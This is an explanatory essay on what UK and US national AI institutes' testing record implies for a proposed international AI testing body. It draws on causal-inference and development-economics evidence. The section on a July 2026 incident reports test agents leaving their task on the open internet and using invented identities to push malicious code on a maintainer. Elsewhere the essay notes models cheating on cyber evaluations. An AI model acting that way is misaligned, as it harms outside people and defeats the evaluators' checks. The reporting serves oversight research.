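# What the record of national AI institutes can and cannot tell us about an international technical body for AI

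## What have national AI institutes done, and what kind of international body is being judged by their record?

A national AI institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI models. Britain and the United States set up the first two in November 2023, the month of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British institute is the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one has done most of its recent work under the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Other governments followed, and since 2024 an international network has linked such bodies from nine countries and the European Union.

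Over the same three years, support has grown for a second proposal, under which states would jointly set up a technical body for AI, much as they once set up the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect nuclear material. People debating this proposal often cite the national institutes as evidence. Supporters can argue that the British institute shows governments can do this kind of work well, while sceptics can reply that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and that an international body with even less backing would fail. Both arguments use the record of one kind of organisation to predict how another would perform. Judging them requires knowing what the institutes did and which international body is meant, since the term "international technical body" covers at least three different things.

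### Frontier models and how governments test them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes quickly, so in its first year AISI chose to test systems likely to match or surpass the best then available. A developer's home state is the country whose law it operates under and whose government can restrict what it shares abroad. Only a few companies build frontier models, and for most of them the home state is the United States.

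Some developers, including the leading Chinese ones, publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the models. The strongest American models are closed, so outsiders can use them only through the company's servers, which apply the company's filters.

Testers evaluate a model by giving it tasks under controlled conditions and scoring what it does. In the simplest version, they give the model several hundred questions and a program marks the answers. AISI has built what it calls evaluation suites, sets of tests that it can run again on each new model. They cover cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, the ability to act autonomously, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society. A set of questions is of little use for testing the ability to act autonomously. Many current models work as agents, using software tools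 and carrying out long chains of steps without a person directing each one, so testers have to give them an environment to work in. For hacking ability, they use a cyber range, a simulated network with its own machines, accounts and security controls. The tester names a target, such as a protected piece of data, and leaves the agent to find a way in.

Testers usually want a frontier model with its safeguards off. The public version has filters that block dangerous requests, so testing it mostly measures the filters. This is one reason a serious evaluation needs the developer's help even when the model is already on sale.

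Success in such a test is strong evidence. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that completed tasks set a lower bound on capability, because the system can do at least that much. Failure is much weaker evidence, since a better prompt or a longer run might have led to success. When AISI raised the limit on how much computing its test agents could use, the measured capability changed noticeably, and so did the apparent speed of progress across the whole frontier. The lower bound can also be wrong if a model cheats, because a score reached by a route the designers did not intend does not show the skill it stands for. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A body that only collected scores would therefore get a good deal wrong, and the work needs people who read through what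 the agent did, step by step.

Pre-deployment access lets a tester examine a model before its developer releases it. This timing matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The developer of a closed model can still patch a weakness after release, though users will have been able to exploit it until then. Testers can get this access by request or by law, and so far the two leading institutes have relied on requests.

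### The British and American institutes

The British institute began as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* says it was founded because governments need to understand AI better to make effective policy for it. From the start, the evidence it gathered was also meant to lay the foundations for "technically grounded international governance". The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and grew out of a taskforce that started in 2023 with £100 million of public money. In May 2024 it had a little over 30 researchers. It now reports over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that they came for less than the private sector pays.

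The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Department of Commerce. It started with far less money. The EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an entry in an unofficial wiki, puts its initial budget at $10 million in March 2024. The institute was renamed CAISI in June 2025. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* reports that the Trump administration decided in September 2026 to call AI "Super Intelligence". The institute is now called CAISSI, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Nearly everything in its record so far dates from its time as CAISI.

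Neither institute is a regulator. The American centre's remit is to reach voluntary agreements with developers, and the framework the White House settled in August 2026 for testing the hacking ability of advanced models is also voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The British institute, AISI, could gain a power to compel only through new legislation, and it does not appear to want one. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it does not wish to mandate requirements and instead offers its expertise to an industry-wide effort on standards. Companies therefore give the testers access because they see some advantage in it, or because they want to stay on good terms with a government that could legislate. AISI's access to new models also depends on Washington, which put it on hold for 17 days in the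 autumn of 2026.

### What the two institutes have produced

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. It also announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre had renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, bringing the total to five developers. The agreements provide for evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and joint research, and they allow testing in classified settings. Developers often give the centre versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Specialists from other parts of the US government can take part in evaluations through the TRAINS Taskforce.

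The figure of forty evaluations measures how much testing was done, so it cannot prove that the testing had an effect. The announcement gives no results and no example of the voluntary product improvements it mentions, so an outsider cannot work out how often a test changed a release. These omissions may be unavoidable when the product is unreleased and the findings bear on national security.

The evaluations that the centre does discuss in public are mostly of Chinese models. According to NIST, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It later tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. Both models are open-weight, so nobody had to ask a Chinese company for permission, and any group with skilled staff and enough computers, including an international one, could have done the same work. The centre also writes guidance. Its latest draft, on how to measure the extra ability that a model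 gives its user, is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

The British record is longer and easier to inspect. The institute had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024, and later that year it published two joint tests with its American counterpart, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and on OpenAI's o1 in December. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who judge the institute "highly effective". They take the count from the annual report of the institute's own department, so the government is describing its own work. The count is still plausible, because finding weaknesses in safeguards takes patience and skill in attacking them, and the institute has published enough of its methods for other researchers to see that it has both.

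In April 2024 the British institute released Inspect, a free software framework for building and running evaluations. It handles the prompts and the tools that a model may use, and it can have a second model grade the answers. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it, including some in the United States. In June 2026 the institute released more of its internal software in an "engineering playbook". Inspect is the clearest example of something an international body could inherit on its first day, since it requires no clearance and no company's consent.

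The institute also publishes findings about the field as a whole. It found, for example, that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. When a closed model shows a dangerous skill, a government can use this gap to estimate how long it has to prepare before open models match it.

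The most striking result came on 1 December, when AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range, in every completed run. No model had finished even an easier range, a small and weakly defended company network, until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did in April. Zero Energy was meant to be much harder and, unlike earlier ranges, contained no weak path for the model to find. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design.

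Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models had their cyber safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than the institute intended, so the result does not directly apply to a live company with a security team. It still supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" on its own risk scale, and it provides an outside check on that claim, which no company can provide for itself. The institute had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November,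 and OpenAI launched the model within days.

The range took five months to build, and the models beat it the first time the institute tested them on it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected it to remain unbeaten for much longer. Tests of frontier models stop being useful as the models improve, so an international tester would need to be building its next test while still using the current one, with staff who know what the latest models can do.

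Institutes in countries without leading developers have produced different kinds of work. Japan's institute published guides in September 2024 to safety evaluation and to red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Singapore's has led joint tests within the international network. Canada's puts much of its effort into funding research, and South Korea's opened in late 2024 inside a state electronics laboratory. Kenya's role is hard to see from outside except in the network's joint documents. None of this work is a published test of an unreleased frontier model, and the American institute is the only foreign one that shares a pre-deployment test in the British institute's list of publications. The contrast suggests that having a leading developer in the country may help an institute test models before release, but the institutes also differ in age, size and funding.

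### The testing incident of July 2026

The record includes one serious failure. In late July 2026, AI agents that the British institute (AISI) was testing acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. AISI disclosed this in August in its unusually frank *Incident Report*.

In a routine exercise to compare an existing cyber range with a new one, the institute ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of the runs an agent went outside its task, and the institute counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no real-world harm, but conceded that in several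 cases harm had been only narrowly avoided, because someone was vigilant.

The agents were trying to solve the task, and nobody had instructed them to deceive anyone. Several decisions by the testers made the behaviour possible. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so that they would have the tools a human attacker has, and had also deliberately switched off the developers' filters. Some of the task instructions contained an error that led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. That explains only part of the behaviour, because agents with correct instructions did the same in other runs. The institute had no system for monitoring the runs as they happened. General security monitoring flagged odd traffic on 28 July, three days after the first of the actions, and the team shut everything down within about an hour. The institute had judged open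 internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admitted that it had not revisited that judgment soon enough.

AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute could resume most evaluation activity. By then, with help from the NCSC, it had tightened control over internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of tests, and changed how it designs them. The institute had also studied the failure. In a simulation it published on 28 September, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of the same general type more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

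One could read all this as a mark against national institutes, but that seems to me too quick a reading for the facts.

OpenAI listed the British case among several in which its models had reached the public internet during outside testers' cyber evaluations. The risk comes with this kind of testing, so an international agency that tested the same models in the same depth would face it too. The British institute could call on its own country's cyber-defence agency, but a body of many states would have to arrange such help in advance. It would also have to settle whose law applies when an agent being tested in one country attacks a person in another.

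### Three kinds of international body

The loosest form of international body is a network of national bodies, and one already exists. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which took that name in December 2025, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its members compare methods and have run some joint tests. They met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first guidance on best practice, as described in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A network can do whatever its members can do and are willing to share, but it adds no legal power to theirs.

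A scientific panel is a group of appointed experts who review the evidence and tell governments what it supports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is the usual model, and the United Nations now has its own AI panel. Such a body works from what others have published or chosen to submit, so it needs no access to unreleased models, but it also cannot learn what the people with access have not disclosed.

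The third form is an agency with rights to test or inspect. It would have permanent staff, and a treaty would oblige member states to let those staff examine models, computing facilities or company records. No such agency exists for AI. Most people seem to picture this form when they speak of an international body for AI, and it is the furthest from the national record, which consists entirely of testing by consent. Panels and agencies are both intergovernmental technical bodies in the strict sense, because several states create them and they have their own staff or appointed experts. The network is not, because everyone who works in it works for a member.

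These distinctions predate the institutes. In July 2023, Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues described four possible institutions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus about opportunities and risks, as a scientific panel does. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set standards, help states apply them, and perhaps monitor compliance, making it similar to an agency. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology. An AI Safety Project would bring together leading researchers and give them the computing power and model access to study safety on a large scale.

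Governments first set up national institutes and then linked them, an arrangement that followed none of these designs. The institutes took over some of the work that Ho and colleagues had meant for the AI Safety Project, which was safety research by people with privileged access to models, but each institute worked under one government. The national record came to stand in for an international one because there was no international record to examine.

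In September 2026 the idea of an agency returned, now backed by heads of government. The Dutch government published a joint statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The signatories included Friedrich Merz of Germany, Mark Carney of Canada, Ursula von der Leyen for the Commission, and the prime ministers of Norway, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore. They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and assessment by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation. They also asked UN member states to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance, and convene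 states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

"Verify compliance" could mean that inspectors test the models themselves, in which case the British and American record is relevant, for better or worse. It could also mean that officials read what companies and national institutes send them, a job for which skill at breaking into simulated networks hardly matters. The list of absent countries is perhaps more informative than the wording. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign, so the proposal lacks the home states of nearly all frontier developers and the two governments whose institutes supply most of the evidence. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during the UK's coming G20 presidency.

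Two months later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged governments to work out a common global framework for handling the risks of AI within a year. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports his argument that humanity needs international oversight to keep control of the technology. A framework could contain any or all of the three forms.

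The British and American institutes have had four advantages because they are national bodies. Their governments can make laws for companies on their territory. They can employ people with security clearances, which are a state's formal permission to see its classified information. They have partners in their countries' defence and intelligence services. They are also close to developers, the American institute because the developers are in its own country and the British one through offices, recruits and long-standing relationships. An international body would have something different in place of each advantage, depending on its form. Managed access, which appears in the table, is an inspection arrangement that lets inspectors answer an agreed question while unrelated secrets stay hidden.

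| National advantage | Network of national bodies | Scientific panel | Agency with testing or inspection rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic jurisdiction | Each member's own law, which stops at its border | No legal reach; evidence that others publish or submit | Treaty rights, but only in states that join |
| Cleared staff | Each member's cleared staff, who need their government's permission to share | Experts who work mainly from open sources | Confidentiality rules and managed access |
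| Classified defence partnerships | Those of individual members, closed to the rest by default | None; a report that every state can read | None at the start; perhaps agreements with single states, at some cost to neutrality |
| Closeness to developers | Contacts of the members that have them | Personal contacts of the experts, and distance from any one company | A right of entry in place of goodwill, and distance from any one government |

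## When does one organisation's record tell us about a different kind of organisation?

The argument from the national record to an international body has a hopeful form and a sceptical one. The hopeful argument runs like this:

1. National AI institutes have tested frontier models successfully.
2. They succeeded because governments hired skilled technical staff and the staff could examine the models.
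3. An international body could hire similar staff, and it would have everything else that the work in London and Washington depended on.
4. So an international body would test frontier models successfully.

The sceptical argument has the same shape:

1. National AI institutes cannot make an unwilling developer hand over a model.
2. They cannot do so because no law obliges developers to cooperate with them.
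3. An international body would lack such a law too, and would have nothing to put in its place.
4. So an international body could not get a model from an unwilling developer either.

Two people could agree on every detail of the national institutes' record, including how much the American centre's forty-odd evaluations achieved, and still disagree about what it implies for an international body, if one thinks the new body would share the conditions that produced that record and the other doesn't.

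The sceptics' argument that a body with less backing would do even worse holds only if every difference between the two organisations puts the international one at a disadvantage. But a treaty that obliged its members to open their companies to inspectors might help the international body, because it would give it a power that neither the British nor the American institute has.

In this section's worked examples, a "success" is one evaluation in which the tester examines a frontier model before release and learns something about its risks.

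### External validity and support factors

External validity is the degree to which a result found in one setting holds in another. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2011) distinguishes the claim that a treatment "works somewhere" from the claim that it will work for us. A randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, can establish very firmly that the treatment helped some of the people in it. But Cartwright argues that the trial is no better a basis for predicting what will happen elsewhere than any other knowledge that the treatment once caused the outcome in somebody.

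A government body built a hard cyber range and tested unreleased models on it, so governments can do at least some of this work. That establishes a "works somewhere" claim. The institutes' record still falls short of a trial, because nobody assigned some countries to have an institute and others to go without.

Predicting that a policy will work in a new place because it worked elsewhere takes further assumptions, which Cartwright set out in a talk reported in *Making your policy work for you*. The policy must have worked in the original place because of some causal principle, and the same principle must hold in the new one. Both places must also have the support factors, which are the background conditions a cause needs to produce its usual effect.

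In a standard example, smaller classes helped pupils in Tennessee, and California wanted the same benefit. Hardie and Cartwright (2012), in *Evidence alone is not enough*, point out that California could not learn from the Tennessee result which "helping factors" small classes needed. These included enough adequate teachers and enough space, and an official could identify them only by thinking through how and why the Tennessee programme had worked. They call this a horizontal search. They also cite a nutrition programme in Bangladesh that failed despite being modelled on a successful one in Tamil Nadu.

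A horizontal search for what the British institute's hardest cyber test relied on turns up models with their safeguards off, a security firm, the national cyber-defence agency, and staff who could read what the agents did. An international body could easily hire the security firm. It would have to find a substitute for the cyber-defence agency, and it might or might not get models with their safeguards off.

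The new body could still succeed without one item on the list. *Causal inference and random trials* (2013) explains that Cartwright and her co-author Jeremy Hardie think of causes much as the philosopher J. L. Mackie did. A cause is usually one part of a package that is enough to produce the effect. The package would fail without that part, but the part is not enough alone, and other packages might also work. Goodwill, a shared capital city and a government that could legislate make up one package that gets a tester into a company. A treaty right of entry, with member states to enforce it, might make up another. The hopeful argument therefore fails if the new body lacks any part of the old package and has no replacement, while the sceptical argument fails if a different package would work. The record does not show whether either condition holds, because the institutes have only ever tried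 one package.

### Carrying a success rate from one body to another

A list of missing support factors shows that a prediction could be wrong, but not by how much. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) remark in *External Validity* that researchers like to cite such threats to validity because doing so looks prudent, but seldom state the assumptions under which a result would apply in a new setting. They set out to state those assumptions.

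In the simplest example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and measure a treatment's effect in each age group. They then want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond the same way in both cities, the researchers can calculate this without a trial in New York, by averaging the Los Angeles effects with each age group weighted by its share of New York's population.

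The same calculation works for testing bodies. In place of age, let z be whether the developer's home state permits the tester to have access:

P*(success) = sum over z of P(success given z) × P*(z)

P is a probability in the old setting and P* is one in the new setting. Here z has only two values, permission and no permission, so the sum has two terms.

The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose an evaluation succeeds with probability 0.9 when the home state permits access and 0.1 when it does not. Suppose also that a home state permits access with probability 0.95 for its own institute and 0.4 for an international body.

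| Tester | With permission | Without permission | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home institute | 0.9 × 0.95 | 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.86 |
| International body | 0.9 × 0.4 | 0.1 × 0.6 | 0.42 |

The international body's success rate is 0.42, about half the institute's 0.86, although its staff are just as good and use the same tests. Applying the national rate to the international body would therefore greatly overestimate its success. The body can still do the job, since it does well whenever it has permission to evaluate. Getting permission more often would help more than improving the tests. If a treaty raised the chance of permission from 0.4 to 0.8, the success rate would rise to 0.74. Perfecting the tests, so that every evaluation with permission succeeded, would raise it only to 0.46.

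The arithmetic depends on one large assumption, that the 0.9 and the 0.1 stay the same when the tester changes. Pearl and Bareinboim vary their example to show how this assumption can fail.

Suppose the Los Angeles researchers had recorded people's language skills instead of their ages. Language skill is correlated with age but does not change the treatment's effect. If New Yorkers learn the language earlier in life, then a New Yorker and a Los Angeles resident with equal skills will differ in age, and weighting by skill will mislead. The equivalent for AI would be to let z stand for a signed agreement between the tester and the developer. The American centre has agreements with five developers, but a company may sign partly because it wants to stay on good terms with Washington. An international body might also sign agreements with five developers but get less from them.

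Their other variation concerns a z that the treatment itself changes, such as blood pressure in a drug trial. The right weights are then those that would hold after treatment, not today's. Permission from a home state looks very much like this kind of variable. A government that had helped to found an international body and sat on its board might let it see more than foreign testers see now, or less if a rival government also sat on the board. Washington held up the British institute's access for 17 days in autumn 2026, which is evidence of how the United States treats a close ally's institute, but not of what it would allow a treaty body it had joined.

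Pearl and Bareinboim use a causal diagram for such questions and mark each mechanism that might differ between the two places. The researcher assumes that any unmarked mechanism is the same in both. Marking every mechanism would be the most cautious choice, but then no findings could be carried over from one place to the other. For testing bodies, the scoring of a model's answers could reasonably go unmarked, because the same software run on the same model should give much the same score whichever organisation runs it. Permission, recruitment and the handling of classified information all need to be marked.

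### A case the record does not contain

Reweighting also works only if the original data include some cases of every kind found in the new setting. If a Los Angeles trial included nobody over eighty, researchers could not reweight its results to estimate the effect on people over eighty in New York. Allcott (2015) calls this condition "external overlap" in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*.

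The formula does not help with security clearances. Both leading institutes have had cleared staff to call on, so neither has a record of working without them. Let z now stand for whether the tester has cleared staff, and suppose that the international body has none. The formula then reduces to the probability of success without cleared staff, and the national record is consistent with any value from 0 to 1. Four hundred more evaluations by the same two institutes would not narrow that range, because they would all come from organisations with cleared staff.

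An outsider could narrow the range a little by looking for evaluations that needed no classified information. The American centre's tests of Chinese open-weight models are plausible candidates. But the people who ran those tests had colleagues with security clearances who could help choose what to test and judge whether a result mattered. Any real estimate has to come from other evidence, such as the experience of organisations that did comparable technical work without clearances, or an argument about exactly what clearances contribute.

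The record is more useful for judging what difference a company's permission makes. The institutes have tested some models with the company's help and open-weight models without asking anyone's permission. This allows only a rough comparison, because the models also differ.

### What happened when another organisation ran the same programme

Nobody has moved an AI testing programme from a national body to an international one and measured the result. But development economists have measured the results of a similar change, because governments often take over programmes that charities have run well on a small scale.

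Charities in Kenya had got good results by hiring extra teachers on short contracts, and the government planned to do the same nationwide. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, ran a trial while the reform was under way. They randomly divided 192 government primary schools from all eight provinces into three groups of 64. One group got no extra teacher, the Ministry of Education ran the programme in the second, and the charity World Vision ran it in the third. The contracts were identical, and the trial lasted from June 2010 to October 2011.

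Pupils' test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the schools where the charity ran the programme. Where the government ran it, the effect was 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Recruitment does not seem to explain the gap, since 88% of the government's schools and 86% of the charity's hired a teacher at some point. However, the charity's posts stayed filled somewhat longer.

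The result depends on adjusting for how pupils scored before the trial. Without the adjustment, the effects were almost the same, at 0.15 for the charity and 0.12 for the government. Bold and colleagues argue that the adjustment is justified because the government's schools happened to start out ahead. They checked for signs of interference with the random draw and for signs that the tests had measured the groups differently, and found no cause for concern. Their defence is reasonable, but the finding is a little less certain than its frequent citation suggests.

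Their explanations for the gap, which they call tentative, bear more closely on AI. The plan to hire 18,000 contract teachers provoked the national teachers' union, which demanded permanent jobs for all of them. The smaller organisation had not faced such opposition. Teachers working for the government had reason to think their contracts would become permanent however they performed, and the controversy seems to have weakened the incentive that made the programme work. The government was also worse at ordinary administration. Its teachers waited longer for their pay, and longer delays went with smaller gains for pupils.

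An international AI body could run into both problems. A treaty agency with rights of inspection would give companies and governments more reason to organise against it than a small institute that relies on polite requests. A new agency answerable to many states might also be slow to hire people and pay suppliers. The trial also varied how teachers were hired. The charity did best when schools did the hiring, and the government did best when it hired centrally, although the groups behind that comparison were small. So even if an international body can do the work, the British institute's methods may not suit it.

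The analogy is weak in some places. The Kenyan comparison was between a charity and a ministry with limited control over its district offices, and a well-funded international agency need not resemble that ministry. Both Kenyan organisations also worked under the same law and in the same sort of schools, whereas an international body would work under different law from the national institutes and might deal with different companies. The warning that identical contracts can work differently when a different organisation administers them still applies.

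One trial could be a fluke, but the economist Eva Vivalt collected hundreds of evaluations of development programmes to see how well one result predicts another. Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, found large differences between studies of the same kind of programme. Programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after allowing for the size of the study. Collins, in *Generalisability*, reports that the data covered 635 papers, 15,024 estimates and 20 types of programme. Using one study to predict the effect in a similar one gave the right direction 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and a simple prediction of the size was likely to be off by about 249%. Earlier slides by Vivalt (2019) gave 67% for predicting the direction.

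The slides show that predictability depends heavily on the type of programme. The effects of bed nets on malaria, conditional cash payments on enrolment and text-message reminders on attendance were among the few whose direction could be predicted correctly at least 90% of the time. For most outcomes of small loans and personal finance lessons, prediction was barely better than chance. Bed nets work in a direct and mostly physical way, while a loan helps only if the borrower and lender both do their part and the local market is favourable. By the same reasoning, software for testing should be easier to transfer between organisations than a good relationship with a company.

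When results are this scattered, the economists Glennerster and Bates favour carrying over mechanisms, meaning the reasons a programme works, rather than averages. Vivalt replies, in *Do Prof Eva Vivalt’s results show ‘evidence-based’ development isn’t all it’s cut out to be?*, that this will help but won't completely solve the problem, because details of implementation matter as well. Vivalt also found that geography made little or no difference to results. If that holds for AI testing, the host city matters less than who runs the tests and how.

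The 61% is not the probability that an international AI body would succeed. Many development programmes have effects close to zero, where a small disturbance can flip the sign, whereas a test in which a model breaks into the target network in all twelve runs gives a result far from zero. Vivalt also had hundreds of measured effects to compare, while the AI institutes mostly report activities, such as evaluations completed and weaknesses found, and share no common measure of success. Without one, prediction is harder, so the development studies give no reason to be more confident about AI than about schools and clinics. Schorfheide and You (2025), in *Uncertainty in Empirical Economics*, used baseline studies to predict the results of later validation studies. They found that the uncertainty researchers had reported did not match how often their estimates held up, which is another reason for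 caution.

### Early and willing participants

Neither the first countries to set up AI institutes nor the first companies to give them access were a random sample. Allcott's study measures how much this kind of selection can distort a prediction, in a setting where prediction should have been easy.

The American company Opower worked with electricity suppliers to send households letters that compared their electricity use with their neighbours' and gave tips for saving. Nearly every supplier withheld the letters from a random group of households, so the results came from randomised trials. Allcott had results from 111 of these trials, covering 8.6 million households. In the first ten, the letters cut electricity use by an average of 1.7%. Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households in those ten trials to predict the average cut in the next 101. The actual cut averaged 1.26%, and the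 predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, depending on the method.

Adjusting for known differences did not fix the prediction. More homes in the later sites had electric heating, and such homes save more, so adjusting with one method raised the forecast and moved it further from the truth. The adjustment missed the differences that mattered. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 suppliers to sign up the first ten. Suppliers in places with many environmentalists were keener to join, and their customers responded better to the letters. Many suppliers then started with the households that used the most electricity and had the most to save.

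Selection occurs at both levels in AI too. Britain and the United States set up institutes early partly because they already had the researchers, companies and political interest, which also help an institute do good work. Within each country, the developers who agreed to testing were the ones most willing to cooperate. An international body set up to cover everyone would also have to deal with the unwilling, who hardly appear in the existing record.

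Allcott gives a medical example that is closer to AI in one respect, because the outcome depends on the organisation's skill. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation to clear the main artery in the neck. Only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates could take part. The trials found the operation fairly effective, and its use nearly doubled. But death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been the better choice for some patients. The British institute recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so its results show what such people can do. We should expect less from an international body that could not recruit them.

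Selection can also make a programme's effect look smaller than it would be elsewhere. Allcott notes that an organisation keen to try new things may already have several good programmes, so one more adds little. Similarly, the first AI companies to accept testing may have been the ones that already tested their own models carefully, leaving outside testers less to find. A body that gained access to a careless company might then find more than the national institutes have.

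Published results are also selective. Collins reports a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos (2022) of trials in academic journals with 126 trials run by two American "Nudge Units", teams that apply behavioural science to public services. The journal trials raised take-up of what they promoted by an average of 8.7 percentage points, against 1.4 points in the units' trials. Journals' tendency to publish striking results explained about 70% of the difference. AI institutes also choose what to make public, and sometimes have to keep results secret. The British institute did publish a detailed account of its own worst incident, so its public record is not limited to successes.

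Opower's later results should in some ways have been easier to predict than the performance of an international body. Its letters were almost the same everywhere, the first ten sites were large, and the later sites were also American electricity suppliers. Predicting an international body from two leading institutes means going from a few cases to a different kind of organisation, with a service that varies much more. Opower's early results still had some value, because the letters kept saving electricity at the later sites, though less than before.

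### How much an old record should count

Someone who thinks the national record is relevant but imperfect will want to give it partial weight. Medical statisticians often have data from an old trial that only partly resembles the new one, and they can discount the old data using the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000.

A prior is a set of beliefs about an unknown quantity before new evidence comes in. Here the unknown is the international body's success rate. The power prior takes the likelihood of the old data, meaning how probable those data are for each possible success rate, and raises it to a power a between 0 and 1:

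prior = (likelihood of the old data)^a × initial prior, rescaled to sum to one

As *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) explains, this is a compromise between trusting the old data completely, at a = 1, and ignoring them, at a = 0. For success rates the idea is easy to picture, because each old evaluation simply counts as a fraction of one. If the initial prior is uniform, treating every success rate as equally likely, the expected rate is

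(a × old successes + 1) / (a × old evaluations + 2)

Suppose, again only for illustration, that national institutes had succeeded in 18 of 20 evaluations. The last column shows what happens if the new international body then fails in its first three attempts.

| Weight on the old record | Old record counts as | Expected success rate | After three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 out of 20 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
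| 0.1 | 1.8 out of 2 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0 | nothing | 0.50 | 0.20 |

At full weight, three failures in a row barely lower the expected success rate, and it would take 17 to bring it below one half. At one-tenth weight, it would take only two. The choice of weight therefore matters most after the new body has started work, because it determines how quickly its founders should conclude that it is not going well.

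Discounting also widens the range of plausible success rates, raising the standard deviation from about 0.07 at full weight to about 0.20 at one-tenth. The expected rate drops from 0.86 to 0.70 because discounting moves it towards one half, the mean of the uniform prior. The drop is not evidence that the international body would do worse. If the national institutes had succeeded in 2 evaluations out of 20, the same discount would have raised the expected rate from 0.14 to 0.30. Discounting cannot show whether a particular difference between the organisations helps or hurts.

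The right weight depends on how different the two settings are. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for it:

a = d / (2ND + d)

N is the number of old observations, and d is the number of unknown quantities, which is one for a single success rate. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Borrowing old data makes the estimate more precise but also pulls it towards the old setting's answer, and the formula balances these two effects. If the two settings differ at all, the old observations together can never count for more than d/(2D) new ones, however many there are.

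If the true success rates were those in the permission example, 0.86 for national institutes and 0.42 for the international body, twenty national evaluations would be worth about one evaluation by the international body. If the international rate were 0.75, they would be worth about eight. If it were 0.99, they would be worth about two, because a body that did much better than the institutes would also differ from them a great deal. These figures are approximate because Reznik's general derivation assumes larger samples.

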